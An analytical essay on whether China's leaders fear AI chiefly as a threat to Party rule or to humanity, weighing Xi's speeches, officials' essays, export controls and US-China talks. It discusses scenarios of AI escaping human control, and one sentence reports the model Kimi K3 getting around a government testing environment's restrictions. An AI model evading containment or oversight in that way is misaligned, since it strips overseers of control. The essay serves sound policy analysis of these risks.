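MIRI has joined the start of one sentence in the official English translation to the end of the next. Its ellipsis replaces 23 words and a full stop, leaving out two other demands, that the development of AI should be "for the positive, for good and for humanity" and that governments should make oversight "precise and effective". AI's speed appears in the first sentence, with the demand about humanity, and loss of control appears in the second.

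The cut doesn't change the meaning much. In one respect it brings the quotation closer to the Chinese, which ties loss of control to AI's speed more tightly than the official English does. But it also makes loss of control look like Xi's only response to the speed of AI, when it was the third of three. MIRI gained nothing by dropping "for humanity", because the phrase would have helped its case.

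MIRI's introduction changes the meaning of the quotation more than the ellipsis does. Xi asked for measures against loss of control, but he didn't describe an AI escaping. His words would also cover a fleet of delivery robots that stops responding to its operators. Arcesati's paraphrase, that AI systems might run "afoul", is vaguer and closer to what he said.

The memo also moves Xi's call for "a consensus-based global governance framework" to between the two quotations about danger, so a reader would naturally assume that the framework was meant to keep AI under control. In the speech, the phrase is part of Xi's fourth point, which is about the United Nations, common technical standards and help for the Global South.

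The stated purpose of MIRI's memo is to show China's "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". Its quotation from Xi about human control ends just before he complains about "overstretching the national security concept". An American official preparing for talks on coordination would need to know about that complaint, since it suggests what Beijing may ask for in return.

### Chen Yixin's essay and the readings that followed

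In September 2026 several American AI leaders, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced models. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". On 13 September an outlet of the Cyberspace Administration published an essay about the dangers of AI by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, and analysts soon used it to support opposite conclusions.

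*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen described six main risks, including one to the security of the political regime. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen wrote that hostile forces use generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, which he called a "direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". He also discussed cyberattacks, foreign espionage, leaks of sensitive data, foreign restrictions on technology, laws that lag behind AI, and the use of algorithms in war. China Daily's account does not mention a machine escaping human control.

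Several writers found support there for the regime-security reading. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, introduces a French translation of the essay by saying that the Party worries most about what AI could do to its political control. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), emphasises social order instead. She thinks people using the technology to tear society apart is a "more immediate nightmare" for Beijing than rogue AI.

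Chen's essay supports this reading more directly than the May 2023 readout, because he explains how AI could threaten political security. Readers of the readout had to infer a connection from two neighbouring tasks in a list. But Chen is writing three years later, and he is not Xi. His ministry also exists largely to deal with such threats. China Leadership Monitor describes counter-espionage and related "political security" tasks, which the ministry carries out, as prominent features of governance under Xi. Chen's focus on political security is therefore probably due partly to his job.

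The essay also contains material for the other side. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, Chen tells officials to "consider the well-being of all humanity" when they develop AI. A compiler looking for promising signals could have quoted that sentence and left out the rumours.

Reuters argued for the opposite reading the day after the essay appeared. It cited Chen only for his warning that advanced American models could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. It used the Cyberspace Administration's risk framework and Xi's keynote to argue that the Chinese authorities consider an AI escaping human oversight "serious enough to plan for".

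The best evidence for this is a principle that the regulators added to the framework in September 2025, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A commentary on the regulator's website referred to "AI breaking loose" and said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. In his keynote ten months later, Xi used nearly the same wording, 防范失控 (literally "guard against loss of control"). If he took the phrase from the framework, he may also have been referring to threats to human survival and development.

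The same Reuters report also contains the best reason for doubt. In May 2026, two months before the keynote, the same regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, which suggests the phrase means something like an agent that keeps placing orders after the customer has cancelled. When Xi spoke, official documents were therefore using "loss of control" for both a threat to human survival and an ordinary malfunction.

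### Arguments from the kind of state China is

Some writers start from the nature of the Chinese state and rely little on Xi's wording. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* argues that China's approach to technology comes partly from an authoritarian state's need to control a vast, fast-modernising society. It gives equal attention to science's role in rescuing the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse, so it also supports a reading based on fear of falling behind. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* warns that AI's disruptive effects "may be more than the party-state can stomach".

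These are good reasons to expect regime security to be one of the leaders' main worries about any powerful technology. But the same reasoning would apply to social media or satellite television, and it can't settle what Xi meant by a particular phrase.

Lily Kuo of The New York Times adds a reason why Chinese officials might worry less about runaway AI. She writes in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, imposing an internet blackout and detaining the people responsible. A government used to such power may well feel safer than an American laboratory does. That confidence may be misplaced, because a blackout in China would not stop a model running on computers abroad. In August 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government testing environment,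 as Reuters also reported.

The analysts may also be describing different people. The Economist found in 2024 that China's elite was split over AI. A security minister, an internet regulator and a scientist who advises the cabinet could each have a different worst case in mind.

### The inference from neighbouring words

Most of these disagreements come down to four kinds of inference. The first uses the company that AI keeps in a text:

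1. The drafters put AI next to another danger.
2. Drafters group dangers of the same kind.
3. So they see AI as that kind of danger.

Analysts on both sides infer what AI threatens from the topic it follows. AI came after political security in May 2023, which suggests a threat to the Party, and after disaster relief in July 2024, which suggests a threat to the public.

The best objection to interpreting a word from the text around it is that the same word appears in different contexts, and analysts choose how much of the surrounding text to consider. In the keynote, the phrase just before "human control" is about malicious use, and the sentence just after it is about countries that overstretch national security. One reader could conclude that Xi fears criminals, and another that he resents American export controls.

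AI's position in a document is better evidence of what the drafters meant in some cases than in others. Matt Sheehan's reading of the July 2024 decision is stronger than most because the drafters could have grouped AI with protest or foreign interference and didn't. Grammar is better evidence than position. In the keynote, Xi says that faster progress in AI makes measures against loss of control more urgent, so the sentence itself connects the two. Both of these inferences hold up, but the argument that AI threatens the Party because it appeared after political security in a list does not.

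### The inference from silence

Toner's argument about the April 2025 readout can be set out like this:

1. The readout doesn't mention AGI, superintelligence or other recent developments.
2. If these especially interested the leaders, the readout would mention them.
3. So they don't especially interest the leaders.

The second premise is the weak one because editors cut a lot from readouts, as they did with Xi's January 2026 speech. Toner anticipated part of this objection. She called the readout "only one brief glimpse" of the Party's thinking, and said that the leaders did not want to emphasise the newer issues "at least to an external audience".

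Her supporting evidence has also weakened. She described Zheng Nanning, the scientist who lectured the Politburo that day, as an old-school researcher from outside the booming areas. But according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng warned at the World AI Conference three months later that AI might improve itself until people lost control of it. He may not have told the Politburo this in April, but the warning shows that his specialism was a poor guide to his worries.

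Toner persuasively replies that the readout also didn't mention generative AI or large language models, which the editors had no obvious reason to hide, since China regulates generative AI under that name. Someone probably chose to discuss AI in general terms. That would explain the omission of superintelligence without secrecy, but it would also make the omission weaker evidence of what the leaders had been thinking.

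Another problem with the inference is that Xi's remarks on the risks of AI mention neither superintelligence nor political security. If silence ruled out a fear of runaway machines, it would also rule out a fear for the regime.

An omission is stronger evidence when the text is complete. Arcesati had the full keynote when she doubted that the leaders were worried about alignment. Xi did not describe an AI that deceives its makers or pursues its own goals, and no editor had cut such a description from the published speech. Her doubt therefore holds as a point about what Xi was willing to say in public. Toner's inference about the Politburo's interests is much weaker, as she more or less said herself.

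### The inference from new wording

Singer, Lu and, on one point, Wagner and Zhou argue from changes in language:

1. Xi used a phrase about AI's risks that he had not used before.
2. Party drafters seldom change such phrases by accident.
3. So his concern has changed.

Trivium China argues the same way about Xi's July 2026 speech to scientists.

One problem is that Xi's language can become stronger about AI's risks and opportunities at the same time, as in April 2025, when he called both "unprecedented". It is also hard to date changes in his language. His January 2026 words about loss of control became public only in June, so an analyst relying on published texts would have been off by months. Arcesati allows for this by calling the keynote Xi's "first *known* mention" of loss of control specific to AI.

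A third objection comes partly from Singer's own later work. Singer and Sheehan tie the swings in Chinese AI policy to how strong the leaders think China is, and Lu ties official interest in safety to the progress of Chinese models. Stronger language about risk in 2025 and 2026 might then reflect growing confidence more than growing fear, because leaders who think China is catching up have more room to consider safety.

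The answer to all three is that Xi kept returning to the subject. He asked for much the same emergency systems four times between April 2025 and July 2026, and the warnings he gave with them became more specific. Confidence in China's position may explain when he began to speak about the risks, but it doesn't explain why he kept doing so, and it doesn't mean that he invented them.

The passages still support the modest conclusion that Xi takes the risks of AI more seriously than he did in 2018. But new wording rarely shows which risks he means. "Unprecedented" could describe nearly any of them, and "loss of control" narrows the range but still fits more than one.

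### The inference from motive

The last inference starts with what the speaker has to gain:

1. Xi benefits if foreigners see China as responsible about AI.
2. People sometimes say what benefits them without believing it.
3. So his warnings tell us little about what he fears.

The first premise has plenty of support. Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* presents the keynote in those terms. Schaefer sees the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi promoted in the speech, as a counterweight to Western-led bodies. Lu points to a particular audience, the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who signed a 2025 appeal for binding limits on AI. As Chinese models improve, she writes, Chinese leaders have more reason to show such people that they share these concerns.

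But a motive for saying something isn't evidence that it is false. Xi also had some reason not to bring up machines going out of control, because doing so might put off investors and customers. The Jamestown Foundation notes that Shanghai planned as early as 2019 to use the conference to gather innovation resources from around the world. On the other hand, buyers may prefer a supplier who takes safety seriously.

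Chen asked for stronger security reviews and a supervision platform for AI security, which would probably give the security services more to do. Anyone who discounts Xi's statements because of his motives should therefore discount Chen's too. But a motive doesn't make Chen's warning about rumours insincere, and the same applies to what Xi says.

The governments apply this inference to each other. Chinese state media treated American calls for a slowdown as a trick to hold China back, while Donald Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. Each side dismissed the warnings because of who it thought would gain from them. They can't both be right about who would gain, and neither addressed whether the danger was real.

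It is still reasonable to want more evidence when a speaker has something to gain. That makes the January 2026 speech valuable, because Xi gave it in a closed meeting where he had no foreigners to impress.

### Who benefits from each reading?

The analysts have their own aims. MIRI campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI, and an international agreement is much easier to recommend if China's leader already fears losing control. MIRI says at the top of its memo that it chose statements that support coordination, which makes it easier for readers to take the selection into account.

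Singer's position is less clear-cut. In May 2025 he wrote that the Politburo session lent credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association, and the following month he and his colleagues published a long history of the association. Researchers tend to hope that what they study matters. But Singer and his colleagues also described the association's domestic challenges, and readers can check his argument about the session against the readout.

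Analysts who favor the regime-security reading may also be influenced by their work. Scholars of China's security services regularly read about political security, so they may notice it first in a text that also covers floods and food poisoning. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, and The Strategist comes from an Australian security think tank. Writers concerned with rivalry between states are familiar with the idea of a China that cares mainly about the Party and the AI race. That idea also gives their governments less reason to slow AI development.

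Schaefer and Lu both work for commercial consultancies that advise clients on political and regulatory risk. Those clients want to know whether new rules are coming, which may be why Schaefer says so much about testing and open source and doesn't discuss whether Xi fears for the Party or for humanity.

An analyst's conclusion deserves some extra weight when it goes against these interests. Concordia AI works on AI safety and would probably benefit if China's leaders were alarmed by the risks of the most advanced models. Wagner and Zhou still wrote that nobody could confirm whether those risks had been on the Politburo's agenda.

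## Can a threat to the Party be separated from a threat to humanity?

Max Tegmark, a prominent AI scientist, thinks fear for the Party's survival and fear for humanity's lead to the same policy, though analysts usually treat them as rival explanations of what Xi fears. He told CNBC in 2024 that AGI could weaken the Party's hold on China, and he called the contest to build it a "suicide race", according to OODA Loop's *China’s AI balancing act*. BizFocusHub's *Beijing’s delicate balancing act with AI* reports his argument that Washington doesn't need to talk Beijing out of building AGI, because the Chinese government wants to stay in control and would have reason to avoid AGI even if the United States did not exist.

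An earlier version of this argument appears in the South China Morning Post's *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, a column written when most experts thought superintelligence was at least decades away. It points out that Chinese censors ban supernatural stories from film and television because they suggest powerful forces that nobody can control. The column implies that the Party should be wary of superintelligence for the same reason.

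If no human controls an AI, the Party doesn't control it either, so even a leader who cares only about the regime has a reason to prevent that. Other goals could outweigh this reason, so the argument also depends on how likely Chinese leaders think an AI is to escape human control and what they would give up to prevent it. However, an AI that the Party doesn't control could still be firmly under someone else's control, such as an American company's.

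### Do the leaders expect to lose control?

In DigiChina's April 2025 forum, Johanna Costigan writes that Chinese policymakers appear "tacitly supportive" of AGI, provided it is economically useful and has "basic safety mechanisms". She rejects the assumption that China won't develop AGI because the Party would never allow an uncontrollable superhuman intelligence.

Her evidence, the spread of the phrase "paradigm shift", shows little about AGI, but her objection is sound without that evidence. Nobody sets out to build an uncontrollable machine, and leaders who fear one may still fund AGI if they expect their engineers to keep it under control.

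State funding suggests that some officials expect this. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) calls AGI a top-priority project in the Party's technology planning and argues that success would also bind AGI models to Party-state governance. Beijing's city government and the science ministry have backed an institute for AGI since 2020. Hannas, Chang and Chou report in *Wuhan's AI Development* that state-funded researchers in Wuhan are trying to reach AGI by placing AI in real surroundings, where it learns as it goes. The researchers start it off with values the Party has defined.

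Observers disagree about how hard China is trying to build AGI. Kristy Loke points out that Beijing hasn't picked a few AGI champions, and an article in The Wire China describes the AGI race as one between American companies, with Chinese AGI as the justification. Funding a few institutes as a hedge costs a government much less than leading the field. But if China isn't racing, that doesn't prove Tegmark right, because Beijing may lack chips or expect better returns from putting AI in factories.

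### Would they take the risk anyway?

An analyst quoted in Newsio's *China’s AI balancing act* (2024) would "not count on China to limit its own AI capabilities" out of such fears. A leader could fear runaway AI and still build it, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that racing carries a 5% chance that AI escapes all human control. If China holds back alone, that chance falls to 1%, since the Americans might still lose control of their own AI, but there is a 20% chance that Washington uses its lead to end Party rule. If both countries hold back and can check on each other, the chance of an escape is 1% and the chance that Washington ends Party rule is 2%. One leader counts an escape as being as bad as losing power, because either way the Party is finished, while another counts it as ten times worse, because everyone else is finished too. The last two columns show the total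 for each leader after multiplying each chance by how bad that leader thinks the outcome is.

| Choice | AI escapes | US ends Party rule | Expected loss, Party-only leader | Expected loss, leader who fears for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5% | 0% | 5 | 50 |
| Hold back alone | 1% | 20% | 21 | 30 |
| Both hold back, with checks | 1% | 2% | 3 | 12 |

Without an agreement, the Party-only leader races and the other holds back, even though both assign the same probabilities. With these numbers, a leader would hold back alone only if they considered an escape more than five times as bad as losing power.

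But once the risk of escape from racing passes 21%, even the Party-only leader would do better to hold back. Tegmark's argument can therefore work even if escape is improbable, but only if the leader thinks racing would add more to the risk of escape than holding back would add to the risk of losing power to Washington. Xi has asked for measures against loss of control, but he has never said how likely he thinks it is.

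Both leaders in the example prefer a verified agreement to any other outcome, so Xi's acceptance of one wouldn't show which kind of leader he is. Restraint without an agreement would be much stronger evidence.

### Six cases

| Case | Danger to the Party | Danger to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot undermines official ideology | Small for each answer, larger if the answers spread | None |
| AI causes mass unemployment | Serious, through protest and lost growth | Hardship, but people could recover |
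| Terrorists use AI to start a pandemic | Serious, though the Party might survive | Potentially catastrophic |
| AI agents disable a power grid | Serious if the blackout lasts | Limited, unless it leads to war |
| A powerful system obeys a foreign state | Possibly fatal | Depends on what that state does |
| A powerful system obeys the Party perfectly | Very small, apart from rivals inside the Party | Possibly permanent dictatorship |

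The two fears are easiest to separate in the first case. Unemployment is also mainly a danger to the regime, and officials increasingly treat it as one. Sheehan finds in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that fear of losing work to AI has risen sharply over two years and now extends, as far as outsiders can tell, to high-level officials. The Party has also begun to worry about how anxious the public is. Beijing has made this harder by pushing AI into the whole economy so quickly. Singer suggests in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that China might be the first country to have to deal with the resulting changes in the labour market.

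A pandemic would raise both fears at once, for the Party and for humanity. A text from CISS, the strategy centre at Tsinghua University, warns that AI could give small groups, or even individuals, biological capabilities that only state laboratories used to have. It argues that neither China nor the United States would gain from this. A leader who did not care about foreigners would still want to stop terrorists abroad from making a virus, because it could reach Shanghai within days.

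An AI failure that starts as a national problem, such as a blackout, could lead to nuclear war even if the AI isn't very capable. A Tsinghua scholar cited in the newsletter aisafetychina's *China US launch AI dialogue* warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If faulty AI software blacked out Guangzhou during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese commanders might blame the US and retaliate.

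Tegmark's argument is least useful when a powerful system obeys a foreign state. A system that obeys the US government, for example, meets Xi's demand that AI stay "under human control", but the Party doesn't control it. Someone who puts the Party first might prefer a risky Chinese system to a reliable American one, while someone concerned only with whether humans keep control would choose the American one.

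An AI system that obeyed the Party perfectly would remove most of the regime's fears but create a new danger for everyone else. Chinese leaders have always needed soldiers and police who were willing to follow orders. If machines did that work, a future uprising might have no chance, and whoever ruled could rule indefinitely. That would be a humanity-wide catastrophe only if it spread far beyond China and nobody could reverse it. Xi would not be entirely safe either, because the system would have to take orders from particular people, and a rival who gained access to it could use it against him.

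### Does one-party rule make an accident more likely?

The Party's way of protecting itself could also increase the danger to everyone else. In the United States, news coverage of a bad industrial accident often leads to demands for stricter rules, as it did after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in February 2023. The Chinese state restricts such news and has falsified death tolls, so the public has less chance to demand changes.

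A laboratory that briefly lost control of an AI agent might likewise keep quiet to avoid embarrassing local officials, and other laboratories would then repeat the mistake. China's emergency plan forbids officials to conceal incidents, but an official who expects punishment for reporting bad news has a strong reason to break the rule. American companies also have reasons to hide accidents, though journalists and courts have a better chance of exposing them than in China.

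The counterargument is that an authoritarian state can stop things quickly. Lily Kuo makes this point about internet blackouts and arrests. Beijing can also shut down whole industries. According to Singer and Sheehan, in the crackdown that began in 2020 the government showed little hesitation in wrecking industries worth tens of billions of dollars, such as private tutoring. The same power would let it halt every large training run in China if it learned of the danger in time and wanted to act, but secrecy makes it less likely to learn in time. So one-party rule probably makes a problem harder to notice and easier to respond to, and noticing probably matters more for an AI that spreads within hours.

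### What each fear predicts

Leaders with different fears should make different choices about policy.

| Policy | A leader who fears only for the Party | A leader who fears for humanity | China in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing model weights | Allows it where it wins influence abroad | Stops it for models that could help make weapons or escape | Xi encourages open source; draft export controls exempt what is already public |
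| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Tests for disloyal content and for attacks on China | Also tests for weapons knowledge and self-copying, and blocks models that fail | Required tests mostly cover content; testing methods are on the agenda with Washington |
| Limiting China's own frontier training | Only if the risk of escape looks high enough or rivals stop too | Accepts some loss of ground | No announced limit |
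| Verified international limits | Accepts them if they bind rivals and inspectors learn few secrets | Seeks them | Talks and an incident channel, but no limits |

Testing is the least useful of these for now, because regulators may have started with what they could measure.

### Open models and the October export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they plan to ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. The stated reasons sound like Xi's July keynote. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, quotes the commerce ministry on "reinforcing the security bottom line" and ensuring that AI "remains under human control". According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry also wants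 to prevent "the risk of losing control over technologies and their improper proliferation".

That phrase pairs "losing control" with proliferation, so "losing control" probably refers to technology getting into the wrong hands. A model could behave perfectly and still be out of control in this sense because a foreign rival had it. The ministry's example is people using AI to write malicious code that attacks infrastructure and gets past national defences.

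The draft bans the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive state data and from AI agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). These bans mainly protect state secrets. The draft could also restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size) or with certain world-leading capabilities. That limit fits a worry about dangerous models better than the bans do, since larger models tend to be more capable, but it fits a wish to keep China's best technology at home just as well.

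Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers is exempt. This may not be strong evidence against a fear of runaway AI, because the exemption may only reflect that a licensing office can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. The exemption is also narrower than it sounds, since a company that wants to publish a new model above the size limit may still have to deal with the ministry first.

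EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that the draft controls on large models don't cover some digital services, so a foreign customer could use a Chinese model without receiving the technology behind it. A safety regulator might approve of this because a company can watch its users and cut them off, and an official whose main concern is theft might approve too.

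In July, OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarised an account from two people involved in talks between the commerce ministry and Chinese technology companies about how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technology and its star start-ups. This partly answers the question about motive that Rebecca Arcesati left open that month. The controls look mostly like protection for Chinese technology, with some real concern about misuse. They are poor evidence for either a fear of losing power or a fear of human extinction.

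### Limits on training

The draft does nothing to stop Chinese companies from building larger models. Chan reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max already have more than 2 trillion parameters. The government was able to close the tutoring business, so it could also cap the size of training runs, and it seems to have chosen not to.

In September 2026, the foreign ministry also dismissed American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. Opinion outside the government was less hostile. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang find in a later Carnegie article that Chinese technology and policy circles, much like Americans, responded with scepticism rather than rejection.

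This is the best evidence that Xi doesn't hold the strong form of the fear for humanity, which would lead him to slow China down alone. He may still hold a weaker form, believing that a catastrophe is possible but unlikely, or that Chinese restraint would achieve nothing while American companies carried on. Washington hasn't capped training either, and few people would conclude that no American official fears runaway AI.

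### The talks with Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

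The previous attempt at talks, in Geneva in May 2024, stalled. Singer and Sheehan write that Washington sent some of its most technical AI specialists, while the Chinese delegation was more concerned with foreign affairs. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Beijing seemed to regard those talks partly as a way to stabilise relations, as it had the climate talks. If Beijing still sees AI talks this way, its willingness to hold them is only weak evidence that it fears AI.

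The Americans initially described a narrow aim in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the May summit that the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). This aim addresses both fears, because a terrorist with a powerful model threatens the Party as well as everyone else.

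Chinese and American teams discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The summit produced the incident channel and a plan for another round of talks in November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that there were no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps important.

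On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would be the most direct link yet between the talks and dangerous capabilities. But the dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, the governments still hadn't said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

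After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, but his wording, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leaves its scope uncertain. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target might violate the first version but comply with the second. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Without a way to check, each side has to trust what the other says its weapons do.

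None of these steps requires China to let foreigners inspect a data centre or to give up a training run. A leader concerned only with the Party would give up little by taking them, and one who feared for humanity would find them useful but inadequate. Chinese specialists have mostly asked for similarly limited steps. The Tsinghua scholar who warned about misread malfunctions also called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred joint exercises and exchanges on safety testing.

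Distrust over chips makes a larger agreement on AI harder to reach. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Beijing could reasonably suspect that a limit on training would become another way to hold China back. Trump opposes robust regulation of AI, so Xi has not had to decide whether he would accept verified limits.
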